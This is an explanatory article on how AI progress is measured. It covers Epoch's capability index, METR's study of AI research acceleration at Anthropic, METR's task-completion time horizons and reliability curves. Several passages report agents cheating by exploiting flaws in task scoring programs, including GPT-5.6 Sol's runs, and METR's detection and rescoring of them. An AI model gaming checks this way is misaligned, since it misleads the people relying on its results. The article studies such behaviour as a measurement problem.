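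WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have been training their models to work. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so a real change could have been missed. Epoch points out that the three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Skills that are harder to check may well have improved more slowly.

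### What reasoning training and longer answers added

Reasoning models combined extra reinforcement learning with longer answers, and Epoch does not try to separate the effects of the two. But some pairs of closely related models in its data give a rough idea of the combined effect.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of its ordinary model V3. On Epoch AI's scale, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7, and their intervals do not overlap. Epoch AI's data includes an estimate that the extra training took about a fifth as much computing as V3's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. With that fairly modest amount of extra computing, DeepSeek gained about as many points as the whole frontier now gains in half a year. The gain reflects both the new training and R1's longer answers. Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0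 Flash Thinking, gained much less. It scores 136.2, only a point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the month before, and both scores have wide intervals.

OpenAI's "Pro" models work longer on each question than the standard versions, so comparing them gives some idea of what extra computing per answer adds. The Pro version scored 0.3 points higher for GPT-5 and 3.0 points higher for GPT-5.5. These gains are small, but five of the thirteen reasoning models that set a new record were Pro models, so part of the frontier's rise came from OpenAI offering slower and more expensive answers. GPT-5.5 Instant, which is built for quick replies, scores 143.6, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5. Its score is about level with that of o1, from nearly a year and a half earlier. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 may differ in more than the time they take, so the 15.1-point gap probably overstates the effect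 of reasoning.

Reasoning also helps explain why people spoke of a slowdown in 2024 while the index was speeding up, since they were mostly talking about pretraining. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds it ironic that Epoch's faster trend starts around when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. They had some reason to say so, because nobody had clearly beaten GPT-4 for a long time, and press reports in November 2024 described OpenAI's next large model as a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. When OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5, it scored five points below o1, which was already two months old.

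The talk was wrong as a forecast about AI assistants in general. It was more reasonable as a claim that pretraining alone would no longer be enough, but non-reasoning models gained 11 points in a year, which makes even that claim look too pessimistic. The index's flat period was in 2023 and had ended by late 2024.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

Epoch can only measure models that the public can use. To see what came next, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

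thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included test scores for unreleased models, figures for headcount and training computing, staff surveys, internal documents, and what Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

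In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. Much of that material could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

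Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important parts.

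METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before it.

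The estimate depends a good deal on whether it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without the newest of these, Anthropic's estimate was 1.7, which it gave in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

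The estimate also depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

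METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting researchers rather than doing research on its own. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are both right, then without AI, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was less sure about late 2025, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in that period.

The case that AI caused the speedup rests mostly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible, and what staff told it was consistent with AI having doubled the pace. The staff surveys are weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger gain than a doubling. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers little weight,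 because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

METR does not seem to have been looking for this result, which counts in the study's favour. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. However, AECI covers tasks that are easy to grade, so METR may have overstated the improvement on messier work.

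### More money, or more AI?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the faster progress to spending. METR's evidence goes against one form of this explanation. The computing power Anthropic used for training kept growing, but no faster than before, so it cannot easily account for a faster pace.

The remaining possible explanation is more spending on researchers, experiments and better training data. METR saw figures on headcount and on computing in several areas, but outsiders cannot check how much these contributed. This explanation also overlaps with AI assistance, because Anthropic has to run its agents on computing that it could otherwise sell to customers or use for experiments. The same spending can therefore count as both more AI and more investment.

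Progress could keep accelerating on a constant budget if it sped up because each new model makes researchers more effective. If a growing budget caused the speedup, progress should level off when the budget does. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Because the relevant evidence is redacted, outsiders have little basis for ruling out a large role for spending.

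Progress looks steadier when only public models are counted. Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026 was within a point of Epoch AI's straight line, and no model in the data had beaten that score by September, when the line had reached 165. Todd cites outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview on the public trend as well. *Over eight months of progress in two* found a much bigger jump for Mythos on Anthropic's own index, but that index includes internal tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. thezvi had always doubted the steadier reading but accepts that it was valid for anyone who looked only at public models.

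Anthropic could improve faster than before while the frontier as a whole kept its usual pace, because Anthropic was partly catching up. On the public ECI, its best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year. By June 2026 its best model, Fable 5, had scored 162.5, which is a rise of about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. That ratio falls to 1.3 if the second period is extended to September 2026, when Anthropic still had no higher score in the data. Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and slightly ahead nine months later.

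This does not settle how the unreleased models would score. If they are as strong as METR's figures imply, the public frontier should rise above Epoch's line once Anthropic releases them or something similar. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

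### Are the points equal?

Gregory Lewis objects that no index of this kind has units of equal size, as a ruler does. Nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 represents the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. If the units are unequal, a change in points per year may reflect the uneven scale rather than a change in the rate of progress.

The mathematics is on his side. Take every ability and difficulty on the ECI, divide it by ten, and replace it with *e* raised to that power. If *a* and *d* are the new ability and difficulty, the formula becomes

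expected score = *a*^*k* / (*a*^*k* + *d*^*k*)

where *k* is ten times the old steepness. Every predicted score is exactly the same as before, so no test result could favour one scale over the other. But each old step of ten points is now 2.7 times as large as the step below it. A frontier that rose steadily on the old scale now accelerates every year. Someone could equally choose a scale on which the frontier has risen at a constant rate since 2023 and nothing happened in 2024.

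Epoch's choice has some basis, because each extra point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, wherever the model starts. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) But equal gains in points need not make a model equally more useful or take equal effort to achieve.

The objection therefore rules out any claim that the amount of progress per year doubled, unless "amount" just means points on this scale. It applies to Epoch's 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, and to the comparison of 14 with 6, because the non-reasoning and reasoning lines hardly overlap (the first runs from about 126 to 138, the second from about 137 to 162). METR's 1.9 has the same weakness, since Anthropic's models were at a higher level after October 2025 than before. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about the trend, not about the choice of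 scale. "Two years of progress in one" is best read as two years' worth of AECI points.

Claims about the order of models and the dates they were released still hold on any scale that keeps the ranking. GPT-4 led for almost a year. o1 outscored every non-reasoning model of its time, as well as GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. R1 improved on V3, and Anthropic went from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead.

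It is also safe to compare how long two groups took to cross the same stretch of the scale, because that stretch represents the same amount of progress for both, however much that is. The frontier took between ten and eleven months to get from about 146 to about 157. Moonshot, a Chinese company, took a little over eight months, between Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, though it had the advantage of following others.

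Forecasts that stay within the index are safe too. A forecaster can extend Epoch's line to predict the next leading model's position and convert that back into scores on a set of tests, and the size of a point doesn't affect the result. But predicting when assistants will be able to do a week's work requires a scale whose units mean something outside the tests. METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by the hours they take a skilled person, is an attempt at one.

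## Measuring ability by how long a task takes a person

METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon on the original set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third,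 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, all of which a program could score. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems set at eight hours each.

In one of the shortest tasks, the model has to pick out the shell script, a small program for the command line, from a list of four file names. This takes people about three seconds. In a medium task, which takes people 56 minutes, the model has to work out how to convert data between two formats from examples of the same data in both, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task starts from a working program that tests financial trades on past data. The model has to rewrite parts of it to run on graphics chips, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up without losing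 any functions.

A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system where each fix exposes another bug. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours. His counterexample is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the measure is limited in this way. When it later studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the growth rate applies to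 other work better than the horizon does.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived, drawing on METR's own list of differences. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and seldom has to ration a scarce resource.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. So using tidy tasks seems to inflate the horizon more than its growth rate. This evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents do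 substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead.

### The people

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original suite, they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR had no timed attempts and used its researchers' estimates.

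On the two collections of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR leaves the failures out of the ratings. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed more than six, so the ratings may be too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

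A bias in the other direction is probably larger. The people METR times have never seen the code before, whereas most professionals work on projects they know well. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task rated at two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

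The models succeeded on those changes as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. So METR tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That reading is fair, and it makes the headline figures much less impressive. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a capable newcomer a working day, but that an experienced employee might finish in a morning.

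### From success rates to a horizon

METR originally ran each model about eight times on each task and now runs it six times, or around 1,000 runs in all. It counts each result as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the threshold for success represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for instance, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, so 16 variations on one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

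It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with ln *h* in place of ability and ln *t* in place of difficulty. But Epoch estimates a test's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The steepness also varies by model in METR's curve, rather than by test as in the ECI.

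A model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86 should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. A curve this steep was typical of the models in the original study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

For the trend, METR takes the models that set a new record and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

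ln *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date)

The doubling time is ln 2 / *b*. If *b* is 0.0035 per day, for example, the horizon doubles every 198 days. A straight line through logarithms means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of task families, tasks and runs. The resulting intervals are wide for single models but narrower for the trend, because a selection with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together and barely changes the slope.

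### The horizons since GPT-4

METR has changed its measurements several times, so the table lists the versions separately. The original suite dates from March 2025. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks and runs them on different software. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the curve fitting, and the last column gives values from after the correction. Brackets show 95% intervals. The rounded values in the last column come mostly from Lee.

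| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) | – |
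| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 14.5 hours | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | at least 16 hours |

The values in the fourth column grew ninety-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, or six and a half doublings in 32 months. That growth is very large even allowing for the intervals. But GPT-5's interval runs from about two hours to eight, so a difference between neighbouring models is only weak evidence that one is more capable.

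Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with GPT-4's 8, but the tasks it failed were harder. Much of the early progress seems to have come from models noticing their mistakes and trying something else.

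With Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. METR also switched to new software, which lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes.

### How fast the horizon doubles

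The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR published these values in January 2026, again with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196 days for Time Horizon 1.1 rests on old values for those models.

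A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. "The METR trend" could refer to either rate unless the writer specifies the period.

The fall from 196 to 109 days within the original suite is decent evidence that progress sped up, because the tasks stayed the same and only the starting date changed. It fits the change of pace Epoch found in the ECI in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. However, the fit since 2024 uses few models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

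The further fall in doubling time from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 is less convincing, because some of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. With the new suite, GPT-4's estimated horizon dropped by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

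Witkin's sharpest criticism is that the people who set the human times are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Any resulting error would matter more for the horizons than for the doubling time. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler checked this by varying how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

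But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. Suppose METR rates four-minute tasks correctly but rates eight-hour tasks at 16 hours. A model that appears to have gone from 4 minutes to 16 hours has then gone from 4 minutes to 8 hours. That is 6.9 doublings instead of 7.9, so the true doubling time is about 14% longer. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause an error of this sort, and has asked METR for the data to check.

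The measured doubling time may depend on how the human times are defined. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too short for outsiders, especially on the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster.

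Gregory Lewis's objection about unequal units partly applies here too, so a constant doubling time does not mean a constant amount of progress. The horizon is still a concrete measure of each model, because an employer can check a claim such as "half the time, it can do what takes a newcomer three hours."

### Why the measure ran out in 2026

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026 it had very few of the longer ones. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and Time Horizon 1.1 has 31. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted the resulting estimate was very noisy.

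According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take a person under four minutes. Such results give almost no information about whether its horizon is 5 hours or 50, so more short tasks would not have helped. The post includes a somewhat exasperated question about why METR hadn't simply paid for more tasks that take a person 16 hours to five days.

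The cost of timing people probably explains much of it. METR has timed successful attempts for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. The 2,529 hours that people spent on the original suite would cover about 63 attempts at a 40-hour task. If people failed as often as they did on the original longer tasks, only about half of those attempts would produce a usable time.

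Having few tasks also makes the result easier to distort. *How to game the METR plot* found only six tasks in the original suite that would take a person two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training it for such contests, without making it better at software work in general. The post gives no evidence that any company did this on purpose, but a model's strengths in one specialty could also raise its horizon by accident.

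As fewer tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models, the result came to depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and there are almost no longer tasks to test it on. If its success rate falls to 50% when tasks are five times as long, its 50% horizon is 40 hours. But some models have a flatter curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon on the original suite of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. With that ratio, a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 86 hours.

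In March, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are scarce. The penalty was too strong, which made the curve too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons were too long. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to about 12 with no new test runs.

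In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Marcus considers the claim that Mythos broke the chart a red herring, because the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at a stricter standard, such as 80% success. This is a fair point, and a stricter standard would have let METR use these tasks for longer. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% one, it reaches the same limit 2.3 doublings later, which is about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. But METR would still have relied on estimates of how long people take for most of the long tasks.

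Cheating caused even more trouble, because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored these runs. In June 2026, METR put the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the affected runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

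The highest of those values is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not regard any of the figures as robust. For someone who wants to hand work to the model, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a program that passes its tests without working properly is no use to them. That lower figure may still understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly.

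### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's replacement for its old task suite. They gave models tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The best models' horizons are reportedly now close to a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months lies between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The agreement is mildly reassuring, given how many tasks have changed, and it does not support the idea that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was brief. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in METR's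 original chart as four months. The original figure was about seven months, so a reader who compares 3.6 months with four will miss most of the change.

Horizons from the new suite can't be compared directly with the older ones, because they were measured on different tasks. The new figure of a working week is more than twice the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, written earlier in the year, a METR staff member guessed that agents would pass 100 hours on METR-style software tasks by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure it. They did build longer tasks, and the reported horizons are well below 100 hours.

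METR also added a capability index, the MCI, alongside the horizon. An index has a practical advantage at this point, because its builders don't have to pay anyone to spend a week on a task to find out how hard it is. But it lacks the main attraction of METR's method, a unit that people outside the field understand.

The most informative part of the update may be the tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

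METR chose these tasks because they matter for automating AI research. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If models lag at that kind of choice, a long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that they could run a research project by themselves.

Models did make some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". This need not conflict with the verdict of METR's staff, since a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one they would want to use. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

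Two days earlier, OpenAI had published figures on its own researchers' work that some people read as refuting METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in real research by a large and growing margin.

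Naam is right about the level. Putting OpenAI's percentages into METR's formula gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far less than a working week. But if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference between maintainers and contractors could account for much of the gap, since it would turn two hours into 10 to 36. The messiness of real research would have to explain the rest.

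Naam's case is weaker on growth. The same rough calculation gives a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. However, the calculation uses only two percentages at each date, and Naam relies on the stricter 80% standard, where he finds much slower growth between June and October.

Nobody has a doubling time for work that only people can judge. Models went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year, but no one can fit a trend to two verbal ratings. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

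## From succeeding half the time to succeeding reliably

At METR's usual 50% horizon, a model fails half the time. Marcus objects that readers can't learn anything about reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI, from a chart with such a low bar. How far a model is from a 99% success rate depends on how quickly its success rate rises as tasks get shorter, and on whether its failures are spread over all tasks or fall on the same few.

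### One try, any try, every try

An agent with a 90% success rate might fail one attempt in ten at everything. It might also fail every time at one task in ten and never at the rest. Testers can tell the difference by running each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of *k* tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k*. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p* and the tries are independent, the chances for that task are

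at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

all successes = *p*^*k*

With *p* at 0.9, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance is higher if failures cluster on the same tasks, as these three invented agents show.

| Invented agent | One try | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 50% on the rest | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |
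| 100% on nine-tenths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent is the better choice for someone who can check the work and try again, while the third is better for someone who can't, provided they don't give it the tasks it never solves.

The standard way to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs is to calculate what share of the possible sets of *k* test runs contain no failure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) also uses this method. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain no failure, which is 21%. Raising the measured success rate to the power *k* gives too high a result on average. In this example, raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%.

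### A constant chance of failing

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. A long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. Suppose the chance of failing is the same for every minute that a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon *h* is the half-life:

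chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks. It also explains why a model that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. With a 50% chance on Monday's work and 50% on Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

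The horizon for a success rate *p* is

horizon at *p* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For an 80% success rate, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so the horizon is about a third of *h*. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, so the horizon is about a seventieth of *h*. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have a horizon of 3.9 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the 90-minute tasks, so with a constant failure rate they would have succeeded at about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better than AI models at recovering from mistakes. Ord also pointed out that averaging over people of different skill would produce the same pattern.

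### Three curves and their tails

METR's fitted curve gives a different answer. According to METR (2026), the horizon at a success rate *p* is

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

where *β* is the steepness of the curve. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, then (1/4)^(1/*β*) = 1/5, so 1/*β* is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16. For 99%, (1/99)^1.16 is about 1/207. A 12-hour horizon shrinks to 2.4 hours at 80% and about three and a half minutes at 99%.

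Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which engineers and doctors use when the risk of failure changes over time. It replaces *t*/*h* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*h*)^*κ*. When *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *κ* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

| Curve for a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
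|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's logistic curve, *β* = 0.86 | 2.4 hours | 3.5 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | under 1 second |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 2 at 80% success and by a factor of 17 at 99%. We can't tell from the data which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for the other seven, because the two curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success.

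Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than METR has. To be 95% sure that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, testers would need to see it pass about 300 unrelated tasks of similar length without a failure. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks, and their lengths vary widely. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR gives no 99% horizon for these reasons, and adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people on them. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because one in a hundred is enough to make a perfect model appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

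### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton's estimate of *κ* was below 1 for every model, which suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. If the pattern holds, a user can trust an agent more after a good first hour, whereas if mistakes built up, it would be safer to cut a long job into short ones.

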